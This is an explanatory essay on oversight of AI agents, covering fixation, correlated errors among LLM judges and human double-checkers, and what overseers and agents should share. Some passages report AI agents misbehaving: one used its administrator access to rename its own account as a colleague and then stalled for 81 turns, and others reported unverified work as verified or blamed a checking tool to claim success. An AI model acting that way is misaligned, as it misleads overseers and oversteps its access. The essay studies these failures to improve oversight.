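The controllers at Marshall discussed their leak alarms, blamed them on a bubble of vapour and started the pumps again. This is an example of fixation, in which people fail to revise their view of a situation as evidence against it arrives. Paying closer attention might not have solved the problem, because the controllers had already noticed the alarms.

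### Fixation in human teams

*Operating at the Sharp End* (Cook and Woods, 1994) describes a heart operation in which the doctors and a machine's display were wrong about the same thing. The machine controlled the flow of a drug that lowers blood pressure, and it measured the flow by counting drops. Someone had assembled the machine in a way that would let the drug run freely, but a closed valve further down the tube held it back. The machine counted no drops and sounded an alarm. The doctors found the valve, opened it and restarted the machine.

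The drug now poured through in a continuous stream. A stream has no separate drops to count, so the alarm sounded again with the same message, although the problem was now too much flow instead of none. The patient's blood pressure was already falling. The operator concluded that the patient didn't need the drug and pressed the button marked "off", which cut the machine's power but did not stop the flow.

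As the patient's blood pressure fell dangerously low, the doctors searched for a cause. They saw that the machine was off and ruled it out as the cause. They raised the pressure with other drugs and the patient was not harmed, but they noticed the nearly empty bag only when they went to hang another bag beside it.

The doctors reasoned correctly that a machine delivering no drug can't lower blood pressure, but they wrongly assumed that "off" meant the drug had stopped. They treated the falling pressure as a separate problem rather than as evidence against that assumption.

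Cook and Woods explain that the first assessment in a fixation usually fits the information available at the time. The error lies in keeping it when later evidence offers a chance to revise it. They summarise three patterns that De Keyser and Woods described in 1990:

- "Everything but that": people consider many explanations but never the right one, much as the doctors did.
- "This and nothing else": people stick to one explanation or plan, and may repeat an action many times although they can see that it isn't working.
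- "Everything is OK": people discount the signs that anything has gone wrong.

Even careful people can fixate on a wrong answer when the early signs point strongly to it and the signs of the right one come later and are weaker. Researchers have built problems like this into simulated nuclear emergencies. When a tube in a steam generator bursts and nothing else is wrong, radiation appears in a part of the plant where it shouldn't be, and crews diagnose the fault quickly and reliably. In a harder version, a brief power cut disables the radiation alarms, and the seals on the reactor's coolant pumps also leak. The seal leak accounts for some of the burst tube's symptoms, so a crew that finds the leak has less reason to look for a second fault.

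Woods and other researchers reported in 1987 that crews usually need somebody with a fresh view of the situation to break a fixation. A newcomer can help because they have not been fitting each reading into the same explanation.

A fixation can also disable several safeguards at once, even if engineers designed them to fail separately. Woods, Roth and Pople (1987) point out in *Cognitive Environment Simulation* that operators who misread the state of a plant may deliberately turn off several backup systems, as happened at Three Mile Island.

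People can't avoid fixation simply by reacting to every signal. Cook and Woods note that some changes don't matter, and that someone whose attention keeps jumping from one change to another may never form a coherent picture. In 1994, they wrote that researchers had barely studied how practitioners balance this risk against the risk of fixation.

### Unused evidence in failed AI runs

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen et al., 2026) examined the records of 95 failed runs by six multi-agent AI systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. For each run, an annotator identified the earliest error that led to the failure, then checked whether anything recorded before the run failed contradicted that error.

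| What the record contained | Runs | Share of all runs |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence against the error before the failure | 68 | 72% |
| Such evidence, and an agent acted on it | 7 | 7% |
| Such evidence, and an agent acknowledged it but carried on | 19 | 20% |
| Such evidence, and agents received it but never mentioned it | 41 | 43% |
| A warning from an agent or tool that something was off course | 29 | 31% |
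| A response that fully removed the wrong state | 0 | 0% |

In 60 of the 68 runs with contrary evidence (88%), agents received the evidence but did not act on it. In one of these runs, an agent assigned to verify some gyms noted that the distances to them were "simulated", then reported the gyms as verified.

Noticing a problem did not help much either. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by trying again or making a new plan. The new plan usually changed the next action but kept the belief that had caused the trouble, so the agents got stuck again in a slightly different way. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring an agent to its state just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have repeated it.

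The zero in the table is less surprising because the sample includes only failed runs. If an agent had noticed an error and fully corrected it, the run would probably have succeeded and been left out. For the same reason, the 88% doesn't show how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general.

The figures also depend on a language model's judgement, because Claude did the annotation. A separate instance of Claude read each record in full and filled in 38 fields, citing the relevant steps so that readers could check the entries. A program confirmed that the entries followed the required format. For 88 of the runs, Wang and colleagues compared the step where Claude placed the start of the error with the step that people had marked as the decisive mistake. The two were within one step in 59% of these runs. Claude chose a later step in 11 runs, and the researchers checked those by hand.

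These checks give some support to Claude's judgement of when each error began, but not to its judgement that something in the record contradicted the error. Wang and colleagues give no figure for how well human annotators would agree. Claude also had the information that every run had failed. Cook and Woods warn that hindsight makes it easy to decide that a clue should have alerted people, so 72% may be too high.

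#### Waiting for a reply that could not come

Wang and colleagues use a run from another collection to illustrate how such errors develop. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code, then copy it and start a server. The agent was logged in to the company's chat as an administrator. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", then sent a different colleague the question, addressed to Alex.

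The agent spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was still waiting for a reply. Two of the results it received in that time contained evidence of the mistake, but it never reacted to them. When the run ended, it had copied nothing and had not restored the account's name.

This resembles the pattern De Keyser and Woods call "this and nothing else". The silence was weak evidence, since the run lasted only 22 minutes and a busy colleague might take longer to answer. But the agent could never learn by waiting whether it had written to the right person, so it needed to check the message's recipient.

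#### Comparing failed and successful runs

A study that includes both successes and failures can show whether failing to correct errors distinguishes them. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) analysed debates in which several language models answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. It compared 3,211 debates that ended in a wrong answer with 500 that ended in a right one. Language models labelled the errors, and their detailed labels scored 0.84 against human annotators' labels, where 1 is perfect.

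Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates, at 35%. But the models held on to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failed debates and 8% of the successful ones. Part of that gap follows almost by definition, because models that never abandon a wrong framing will rarely reach the right answer.

Pitre and colleagues found that after models had agreed too early in a debate, they were 2.8 times as likely to ignore a tool's result as they were at comparable points in other debates. Early agreement may therefore make the next piece of evidence easier to dismiss, as well as failing to prompt another look. But hard questions could also cause both errors, and Pitre and colleagues did not test whether preventing early agreement would make models heed their tools.

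### Blaming the checking tool

Agents sometimes give a reason for rejecting evidence. In *PARLEY*, Hernandez and Wilson (2026) ran 400 conversations between pairs of agents, 100 on each of four puzzles, with a limit of 30 turns per conversation. All the agents ran on GPT-4o, which is now far behind the best models. The pairs solved the puzzle in 60.5% of the conversations.

In one puzzle, both agents see the same three-by-three grid and have to make it match a target pattern. One can place only crosses and the other only circles, and both can use a tool that checks whether they have finished. In one conversation, the tool reported one remaining difference, but both agents said the grid matched the target perfectly and blamed the reported difference on an error in the tool.

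The two agents ran on the same model and looked at the same grid, so their agreement was poor evidence against the tool. They also had good reason to doubt what they saw, since 97% of the cases of agents misreading an image across the four puzzles came from this puzzle.

Hernandez and Wilson don't report how often agents blamed the tool. They count blaming the tool as a verification failure, a broad group that also includes declaring success too early and losing track of the current state. GPT-4o read all 400 conversations and listed 1,621 failures, 34.7% of them in this group. Verification failures appeared in 89% of the successful conversations and 70% of the unsuccessful ones, so agents often recovered from them. Successful pairs may have checked more often, which gave them more chances to make this kind of mistake.

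Not using feedback was a much better sign of failure. It appeared in 78.5% of unsuccessful conversations and 21.5% of successful ones. In another puzzle, for example, an agent submitted a sequence of four symbols and learned that two were wrong. It tried a second sequence, which also had two wrong, and then submitted the first one again.

Hernandez and Wilson then ran 200 conversations with extra instructions, such as to trust tool results over intuition and never resubmit a failed answer. The success rate rose to 70.5% (p = 0.019). The agents received all the instructions together, so the experiment can't show which ones helped. On the grid puzzle alone, success rose from 73% to 80%, which could be due to chance.

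### When is it reasonable to dismiss an alarm?

Operators are sometimes right to blame the instrument. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error* observes that false alarms play a large and dangerous part in eroding operators' trust in their warning systems. Some of that distrust is justified, because frequent false alarms make each alarm weaker evidence of a real problem.

Bayes' rule shows how much weaker. Suppose one nightly backup in 100 fails, so the odds of failure are 1 to 99. Three warnings can appear: the archive is smaller than usual, the tool finishes early, or an expected log entry is missing. Each appears on 90% of the nights when the backup fails and 10% of the nights when it works, which gives it a likelihood ratio of 9. After one warning, the odds of failure are

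1/99 × 9 = 1/11

The chance that the backup failed is therefore 1 in 12, or about 8%. An engineer is right to believe that the backup is probably good. But opening the archive is so little trouble compared with losing the data that even an 8% chance of failure justifies it.

Now suppose all three warnings appear on the same night. If they occur independently of one another once we know whether the backup worked, the odds of failure become

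1/99 × 9 × 9 × 9 ≈ 7.4

The chance of failure is now about 88%, but an engineer who considers each warning separately may never notice. They may tell themselves that the archive is small because it was a quiet day, that the tool finished early because the server was idle, and that log entries sometimes go missing. Each explanation is plausible, and each time the engineer puts the chance of failure at 8%. They mistakenly start again from odds of 1 to 99 for every warning, instead of from the higher odds they should have reached after the previous one.

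Explaining away each warning separately also hides how unlikely it is that all three explanations are true. All three warnings would appear on only one in 1,000 nights when the backup works (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1), but on 73% of nights when it fails (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

The calculation changes if one harmless event can cause all three warnings. Suppose routine maintenance triggers all three on 5% of good nights, while each warning still appears on 10% of good nights overall. The chance of failure after all three warnings is then only about 13%, barely more than after one. It can therefore be reasonable to explain many alarms by a single cause, as the Marshall controllers did at first.

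The engineer needs evidence that would look different if maintenance, rather than a failure, caused the warnings, such as the maintenance schedule or, better still, the contents of the archive. More warnings of the same kind would not settle the question. If the schedule shows no maintenance that night, the chance of failure rises to about 98%. This is higher than the earlier 88% because maintenance now accounts for half of the false warnings, so a false warning is less likely on a night without maintenance. An engineer who then supposes that someone must have done unscheduled maintenance is explaining away the evidence against the maintenance explanation.

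The two agents in the grid puzzle had less reason to dismiss the contrary evidence than this engineer did. Their excuse depended on the tool being faulty, but the tool had no record of false alarms, so a misread image was the more likely explanation.

### What carries over to a human overseer

Most of this evidence about AI concerns agents checking other agents or themselves. The runs that Wang and colleagues studied involved no people, so their rates don't show how often an engineer would miss the same evidence.

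The contents of the records are more useful, because they don't depend on who reads them. If Claude's annotations are right, 72% of those 95 records contained evidence against the error that a reader could have found. The other 28% contained none, so even a perfect reader would have needed to look elsewhere.

Overseers often read only a summary, however, and in 41 of the runs the agents never mentioned the contrary evidence they had received. An engineer who relied on those agents' messages could share their false belief without being fixated on it, because the messages left out the evidence against it.

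An engineer who sees the evidence may still explain it away, as the doctors did. But agents may go wrong in a different way. Hernandez and Wilson note that people working together tend to favour their own point of view, whereas some of their agents gave way when a partner disagreed, even when the agent was right. If newer agents do the same, an overseer who expresses doubt could break an agent's fixation more easily than a human colleague's. But an overseer who confidently repeats a mistake could also talk the agent out of a correct objection.

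People and agents should weigh alarms in the same way, but an overseer may find this harder to do. An agent working for hours might explain away warnings at steps 40, 200 and 350, and an engineer who checks in occasionally would see at most one of them at a time. If the agent kept a list of every warning it dismissed and why, the engineer could judge them together.

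## How much does a second checker add?

Teams often guard against one checker's mistakes by adding another, such as a second agent that reviews the first agent's work or a colleague who must also approve a deletion. The benefit depends on how often each checker is wrong and how often both are wrong about the same case.

### The chance that both are wrong

Suppose an engineer deletes the old copy of a database only after two checkers say the new archive is good. Checker 1 passes a bad archive with probability p₁ and checker 2 with probability p₂. If their errors were independent, both would pass the same bad archive with probability p₁p₂.

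To allow for shared errors, let X₁ be 1 when checker 1 passes a bad archive and 0 when it catches the problem, and define X₂ likewise for checker 2. The variance of X₁ is p₁(1 − p₁), and the average of X₁X₂ is the chance that both are wrong. By definition, the correlation between their errors is

ρ = [P(both wrong) − p₁p₂] / √(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Rearranging this gives

P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

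The table shows what happens when each checker passes 5% of bad archives. A single checker would pass 50 out of 1,000.

| Correlation ρ | Chance that both are wrong | Bad archives that both pass, out of 1,000 | Chance that checker 2 catches an error checker 1 missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 2 or 3 | 95% |
| 0.5 | 2.6% | 26 | 47.5% |
| 1 | 5% | 50 | 0% |

If ρ is 0.5, an engineer who assumes that the checkers are independent underestimates the risk about tenfold. At ρ = 1, the second checker doesn't reduce the risk at all, though it may increase confidence.

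A less accurate second checker can be the better choice. Suppose checker 2 passes 20% of bad archives instead of 5%, but its errors have a correlation of only 0.1 with checker 1's. Both checkers then pass a bad archive 1.9% of the time, compared with 2.6% when checker 2 is the more accurate one and ρ = 0.5.

### Common causes

Reliability engineers have long had this problem with backup pumps and valves, and often use the beta-factor model to describe it. In this model, a fraction β of each component's failures comes from causes that disable every copy at once, such as a flood that stops both pumps. The other failures strike each copy separately. If each copy fails with probability p, then

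P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

With p = 5% and β = 0.5, this is about 2.6%, the same as for ρ = 0.5. The two measures are nearly equal when failures are rare.

Under the beta-factor model, a third checker may add little because extra copies never reduce the term βp. The second checker cuts the risk from 5% to 2.6%. With three copies, the last term becomes ((1 − β)p)³, which only lowers the total to 2.5%.

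If both checkers of the backup rely on the tool's success message, β is the share of their errors that misleading messages cause. A misunderstanding can also lead to shared errors. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) describes an agent that misreads what a program should do, then writes both the program and its tests from that misreading, so the program passes the tests despite the mistake.

*Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) models a series of checks that share blind spots. Each wrong answer has its own chance, α, of passing any one check, so it passes k checks with probability αᵏ. A wrong answer with α = 0.5 has about a 0.1% chance of passing ten checks, but one with α = 1 passes every check. A checker that is excellent at catching random errors can still miss the errors a particular model tends to make, so the paper recommends testing checkers on that model's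 own errors.

### Programs that people or agents wrote separately

By the 1980s, engineers were using pairs of separately written programs to control an airliner's wing flaps and railway signals in Sweden. They assumed that separate programmers would seldom make the same mistake. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested this assumption. Working from the same specification, 27 students at two universities each wrote a missile-defence program without discussing it with one another. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

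Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs, including six that never failed. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed on the same input about 126 times. This happened 1,255 times, and on two inputs eight programs failed at once.

The common faults that Knight and Leveson first analysed all involved programs from both universities, so contact between classmates doesn't explain them. For example, four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but they can give different results when a computer rounds the numbers. One possible explanation is that some parts of any problem are harder than others, and different people get the hard parts wrong in similar ways.

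Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs from AI coding agents. Two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with the 115 expected if the programs were independent. Among pairs of programs from different agent systems where both had failed at least once, 55% had failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They were supposed to find the smallest circle containing three points, but they calculated the circle passing through all three, which can be larger.

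Voting still reduced failures when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs and took the majority answer. Single programs failed an average of 387 times in a million, while groups of three failed an average of 131 times. Most of the gain came from outvoting one bad program that had failed 10,469 times. About two thirds of the groups never failed, but the rest failed 416 times on average, probably because at least two members had the same fault, which a majority vote cannot correct.

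### Language models that check one another

An overseer might ask another company's model to review an agent's work, in the hope that it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines this using two collections of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. In one, with 71 models, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the other, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company gave the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

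When one model marks another's answers without an answer key, it marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges systematically overrated models less accurate than themselves.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar two models are by comparing how often they agree, A, with how often independent models of the same accuracy would agree, C:

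similarity = (A − C) / (1 − C)

This correction is needed because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Nine judge models gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, rated a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a Llama model as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the test, which had an answer key, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. Across 130 models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes.

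Those models are now old, but newer ones also share many errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), leading models from different companies judged which of two answers was better, and their errors had an average correlation of 0.42. Among Google's Gemini models the correlation was 0.40, so using a different company's model made little difference. If ρ were 0.42 for the two checkers of the backup, they would both pass 22 of every 1,000 bad archives, instead of two or three.

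*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) turns such correlations into an effective number of independent judges. For k judges with an average error correlation of ρ, this number is

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

The nine judges had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them worth n = 2.2 independent judges. Even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, while independent errors would produce fewer than one such item. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these, but the judges also shared a tendency to see contradictions where there were none.

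A vote among many models can do worse than the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the right answer often lost the vote. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

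Adding weaker models can help, as in the earlier example of the less accurate checker. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reports that adding five open-weight models to six leading ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8 on one benchmark. But greater independence did not always make the majority vote more accurate, since weaker models also make more errors.

Some evidence points to less overlap when models check agents' work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) had leading models decide whether such work met a list of requirements. The errors of three of the best models, each from a different company, overlapped by an average of only 16% on research tasks and 21% on coding tasks. One reason is that they differed in strictness. For example, GPT-5.4 often treated optional conditions as compulsory on coding tasks.

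Independent checkers make some of the same errors by chance. If two of them each err on 20% of items, both err on 4% and at least one errs on 36%, an overlap of 11% (4/36). The figures for the three models may therefore still be above chance, but they suggest that a second model can add more on this kind of task than the studies of multiple-choice questions imply.

Asking a model to check its own answer is usually worse than asking a different model. *Verification Mirage* (2026) asked models to check wrong answers to questions about medical images, in a fresh session and without saying which model had produced them. The models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers than those of other models.

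A checker from a different organisation won't necessarily make different errors either. An engineering standard for independent verification requires the checker to be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that two organisations can meet this standard while using the same AI model, and so share its blind spots.

A human overseer has different experience from an AI agent and so might make different mistakes, but how different is uncertain. Goel and colleagues cite earlier work in which image-recognition models trained on more data made mistakes more like people's. Any difference also helps little if the overseer's only information is the agent's report.

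### Checking less because someone else checks

People may also put in less effort when they know somebody else is doing the same job, which psychologists call social loafing. In the formula, this effect raises each person's probability of missing an error, even if ρ stays the same. Research has found similar lapses of attention in people who monitor automation alone.

Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch (2023), in *Lean back or lean in?*, asked 42 students to find defects in pictures of circuit boards. Some worked alone, while others received boards that a robot appeared to have already inspected, with its findings marked in red. All the pictures were blurred, and participants used the mouse to move a small square that brought one area at a time into focus. This let the researchers record how long people searched and how much of each board they saw.

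The robot's marks were perfect for the first three quarters of the session, and then it missed five defects. People working alone found an average of 4.2 of these five, while people working after the robot found 3.3. Yet during the first three quarters, the two groups spent about the same time on each board and uncovered about the same area. Those working after the robot apparently searched as much as the others but paid less attention. The evidence is fairly weak, because a two-sided test on the reported result gives a p-value of about 0.07.

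Human partners can have the same effect. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) reviews two aviation studies in which two-person teams detected no more autopilot failures than people working alone. The researchers suspected that people made less effort in teams, but had not measured effort. Later experiments in a simulated chemical plant did measure it, and people checked the automation less when they had a partner. In one experiment, the two partners together did not check significantly more of the automation's decisions than one person working alone.

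How much a second checker adds also depends on how reliable the first one is. In a document-checking study that Cymek describes, the second reader spent less time and missed more errors after a highly reliable first reader, but not after a less reliable one. A human overseer could therefore review an agent that is usually right less carefully than one that is often wrong.

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a dose of medicine before giving it. For *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of these doses, and nurses completed one for more than 93% of them. But only 36 of the required checks (1.0%) were independent. In nearly all the others, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

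Doses with a required double check were not significantly less likely to involve an error (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21). Very few of the checks were independent, so this is little evidence about independent checks. It does suggest that the usual kind of check achieved little for the time it took, which averaged 6.4 minutes.

Nurses made such checks partly because they were short of staff and time, but some also considered a full check unnecessary for familiar medicines. In *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, one nurse says of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". An engineer might likewise assume that a nightly backup still works because it worked before.

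### Where second checks catch errors

Second checks can still be very useful. In the circuit-board experiment, even the less attentive group found two thirds of the defects that the robot had missed. A company that already had the robot would have missed those defects without the human check.

Cymek's 2024 experiments show a clearer benefit. Participants searched noisy images for a rare target, the letter E, in a task designed to resemble reading mammograms. In the first experiment, partners inspected the same images without seeing each other's marks. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs found 71%. First inspectors found about 50% and second inspectors about 46%, so pairs would have found 73% if their misses were independent. With these averages, the formula gives a ρ of about 0.07.

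This correlation is much lower than those between language models, probably because overlooking a faint letter is largely a matter of chance. Knowing they had a partner did not make these participants search less.

In the second experiment, the second inspectors saw marks that supposedly came from their partners. They spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for the first inspectors. In the final block, the marks stopped appearing even though targets remained. Pairs still found 67% of the targets in that block, while people working alone found 36%. Pairs also raised more false alarms in both experiments.

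In *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two reviews by Claude in fresh sessions together found 64 of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85. That was the best result for a mixed pair, but every mixed pair in the available runs found more of the errors (45–57%) than any pair of Claude reviews (30–43%).

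The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer, rather than from its being a different model from Claude. On the 29 pieces where a comparison was possible, two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The models did have different strengths, though, with Claude scoring higher on code and GPT-5.4 on tutorials.

In the best mixed pair, Claude missed 94 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed 65. The formula gives ρ = 0.31, so their misses overlapped but were far from identical. Song used a program to match the reviewers' comments to the planted errors and did not check the matches by hand, so all these counts are approximate.

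The hospital study also covered 1,577 doses for which the rules let nurses decide whether to double-check. They checked 416 of these, and errors were less likely when they did (odds ratio 0.71). The errors that did occur in checked doses were potentially less severe. A nurse who asks for a check may have a particular doubt, which gives the second nurse something to look for. But nurses who choose to check may also be more careful in other ways, so the check itself may not explain the difference.

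*Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, a review, found only 13 studies, and their quality varied widely. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices responded in *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them* that hospitals should continue to use independent checks judiciously. That seems reasonable, since few of the observed checks were independent.

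The second checkers in these examples had fresh attention, different skills or perhaps a specific doubt. These help when the first checker missed something they could have seen. In the original backup example, the agent missed nothing, and an attentive colleague reading the same success message would probably have believed it too. At Marshall, a second analyst only repeated the first one's diagnosis, and the outsider who corrected them had no special skill in reading alarms but knew there was oil in the creek.

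## Should the overseer and the agent work from the same information?

The caller who ended the Marshall spill knew something that the control room didn't, which suggests that an overseer should have different information from the agent. But people who know different things can misunderstand each other and waste time. Researchers have argued since at least 1993 about how much knowledge team members should have in common.

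### The case for sharing

Some researchers think teams do better when members can see one another's information on shared displays and have shared mental models, meaning they understand the task in similar ways. Two people with a shared mental model can draw the same conclusion from a reading without discussing it. Endsley and Jones cite a 1991 study by Mosier and Chidester in which better aircrews communicated less often than worse ones. They think shared mental models are the most likely reason, though crews whose flights were going well may also have had less to discuss.

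*Information Dissonance, Shared Mental Models and Shared Displays* (Bolstad and Endsley, 1998) tested the idea with 16 pairs of people defending a simulated base. An intelligence officer identified approaching aircraft from three sensors, and an air commander decided which to shoot down. In half the pairs, the partners read each other's job descriptions and planned a strategy together, while the rest learned only their own jobs. Every pair played five ten-minute rounds in which the partners could see each other's screens and five in which they couldn't.

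Pairs who knew each other's jobs averaged 150 penalty points per round, compared with 218 for the others. Their intelligence officers also identified aircraft faster, which gave the commanders more time.

Shared screens slowed the officers down, probably because they spent time looking at the commander's screen. But officers were fastest in the rounds after the researchers took a shared view away. Pairs who started without a shared view averaged 244 penalty points in those rounds, the most in any condition. Bolstad and Endsley conclude that seeing the other screen taught people about their partner's job, but distracted them once they had learned it.

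These results show that sharing helps people coordinate, but not whether commanders who could see the sensor readings caught the officers' mistakes. How the officers handled missing readings is more relevant to shared errors. When the most reliable sensor disagreed with the other two, officers identified fewer than 60% of aircraft correctly, but when it gave no reading, their accuracy hardly suffered. They apparently assumed that the missing reading would have agreed with the others. That assumption worked well in the experiment, but an engineer who sees only a backup tool's success message could similarly assume that any missing information would agree with it.

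The US National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) extends the case for sharing information to teams that include AI. It warns that people and AI systems gather information differently and probably interpret it differently, so their understanding of a situation can easily diverge. It therefore proposes displays that bring the two into line, and recommends fitting each display to its user's role, with the option of viewing a teammate's information when needed. It also calls for further research on how much awareness a person and an AI system need to share.

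### The case for compatible pictures

Salmon, Stanton and colleagues (2007), in *What Really Is Going On?*, argue that team members need compatible pictures of a situation more than shared ones. They say each member, like a cog in a machine, has to connect with their neighbours but needn't know about everyone else. Their theory, distributed situation awareness, treats awareness as a property of the whole system of people and equipment. No member has the full picture, but one member can make up for gaps in another's, and ideally each knows where to find the information they lack. In the backup example, the agent might monitor the tool's output while the engineer monitored the archive's size.

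Sørensen (2012), in *Distributed Situation Awareness*, found that teams with more distributed awareness did better on command-and-control tasks. In her case studies, the more effective teams also communicated a lot, unlike Mosier and Chidester's aircrews. Perhaps pilots looking at the same instruments have less to tell each other than people who each hold part of the information. These findings are correlations, and the amount a team talks doesn't show whether its beliefs are true.

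The two camps agree more than they appear to. Endsley and Jones also reject sharing everything, because irrelevant details make it harder to find the useful ones. Salmon and colleagues accept that team members may have some goals and knowledge in common. A harder question is whether the overseer and the agent should learn a fact they both need, such as whether the archive contains the data, from the same source or from different ones.

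### When sharing hides errors

In 1993, Duffy asked why a team needs several people if they all think alike. Endsley and Jones replied that people with different jobs don't need identical mental models, and that some overlap helps as long as the shared understanding is accurate. This is a good answer for a pilot and a weapons officer, who each have work to do even when they agree, but less so for an overseer, whose job is to notice when the shared understanding is wrong.

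Whether a given kind of sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on whether it removes more errors than it removes disagreements that would have exposed errors. Suppose the engineer and the agent each misjudge 10% of backups, and their errors are independent. Sharing information halves both error rates but raises the correlation between their errors to 0.5. The formula for two checkers then gives these results:

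| Outcome | Separate information | Shared information |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 81% | 92.6% |
| One is wrong, so they disagree | 18% | 4.8% |
| Both are wrong, so they agree | 1% | 2.6% |

Sharing prevents most of the errors but makes undetected ones more than twice as common. If every disagreement leads to a check that finds the truth, sharing is worthwhile only when an undetected error is less than about eight times as bad as having to resolve a disagreement. That might be true of a wrong filename, but losing a database is far worse than having to do eight checks.

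If sharing raised the correlation only to 0.1, both would be wrong 0.7% of the time, and sharing would be better in every respect. So it matters which kinds of sharing make the two parties' errors more correlated. An agent can share its goal, its plan, its evidence and its conclusion, and the case for sharing differs for each.

### Goals and plans

The goal is the safest of these to share, ideally before work starts. Bolstad and Endsley's pairs benefited from knowing what their partners were trying to do. An agent told only to run the backup tool may stop once the tool reports success, but an agent that knows the engineer wants to be able to restore the data has a reason to test the archive. The engineer should still keep the goal separate from claims about the system, such as "this is the test server", which the agent may accept without checking.

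Sharing a plan in advance is also useful, because the overseer can object to a step or decide which results to check. After the work is done, however, a sensible plan can make a wrong result look right. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied people checking answers from a web-browsing agent. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process had seemed reasonable.

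In one of the studies, 12 people checked answers using different kinds of summaries of the agent's work. They recognized wrong answers as wrong 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The two kinds of summaries were used for different tasks, so the flowchart result may be lower because its tasks were harder.

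The researchers then built the list into a full interface and compared it with the ordinary one, using 12 new participants. People who spotted an error took an average of 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the list and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much in a study of this size. But when people accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the list and 3.6 without it. The researchers had filled in the list from the agent's own account, so if the agent wrongly believed it had met a requirement, the participant saw a green tick.

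In *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026) call for ways to see an agent's plans, but also what it has noticed, how it understands the task and the user's intentions, and what it expects to happen next. People could then compare the agent's expectations with their own. For example, an engineer who expects a backup to produce a 40-gigabyte archive might discover before it runs that the agent expects 2 gigabytes.

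Lou and colleagues also warn that quick agreement can hide differences in reasoning, and that people can share an agent's view of a task while losing track of how it makes decisions. Their paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't test whether greater visibility improves oversight. Greater visibility might also do little about a mistake that the engineer and the agent share.

### Evidence

The best support for sharing evidence comes from *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study in which people checked facts in AI-written sentences. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. Different groups of people saw different parts of this work. The main comparison used 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence and was right about 60% of the time.

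When the assistant's verdict was correct, people who saw only the search results and quotations were right 79% of the time, compared with 71% for people working without help. When the verdict was wrong, the two groups did about equally well (64% and 62%). People who also saw the assistant's reasoning and verdict were right 86% of the time when the verdict was correct, but did significantly worse than unassisted people when it was wrong. Evidence alone was the only form of help that improved accuracy when the assistant was right without reducing it when the assistant was wrong.

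In a later round, when the raters had more practice, evidence alone no longer helped, and adding the assistant's reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than having no help.

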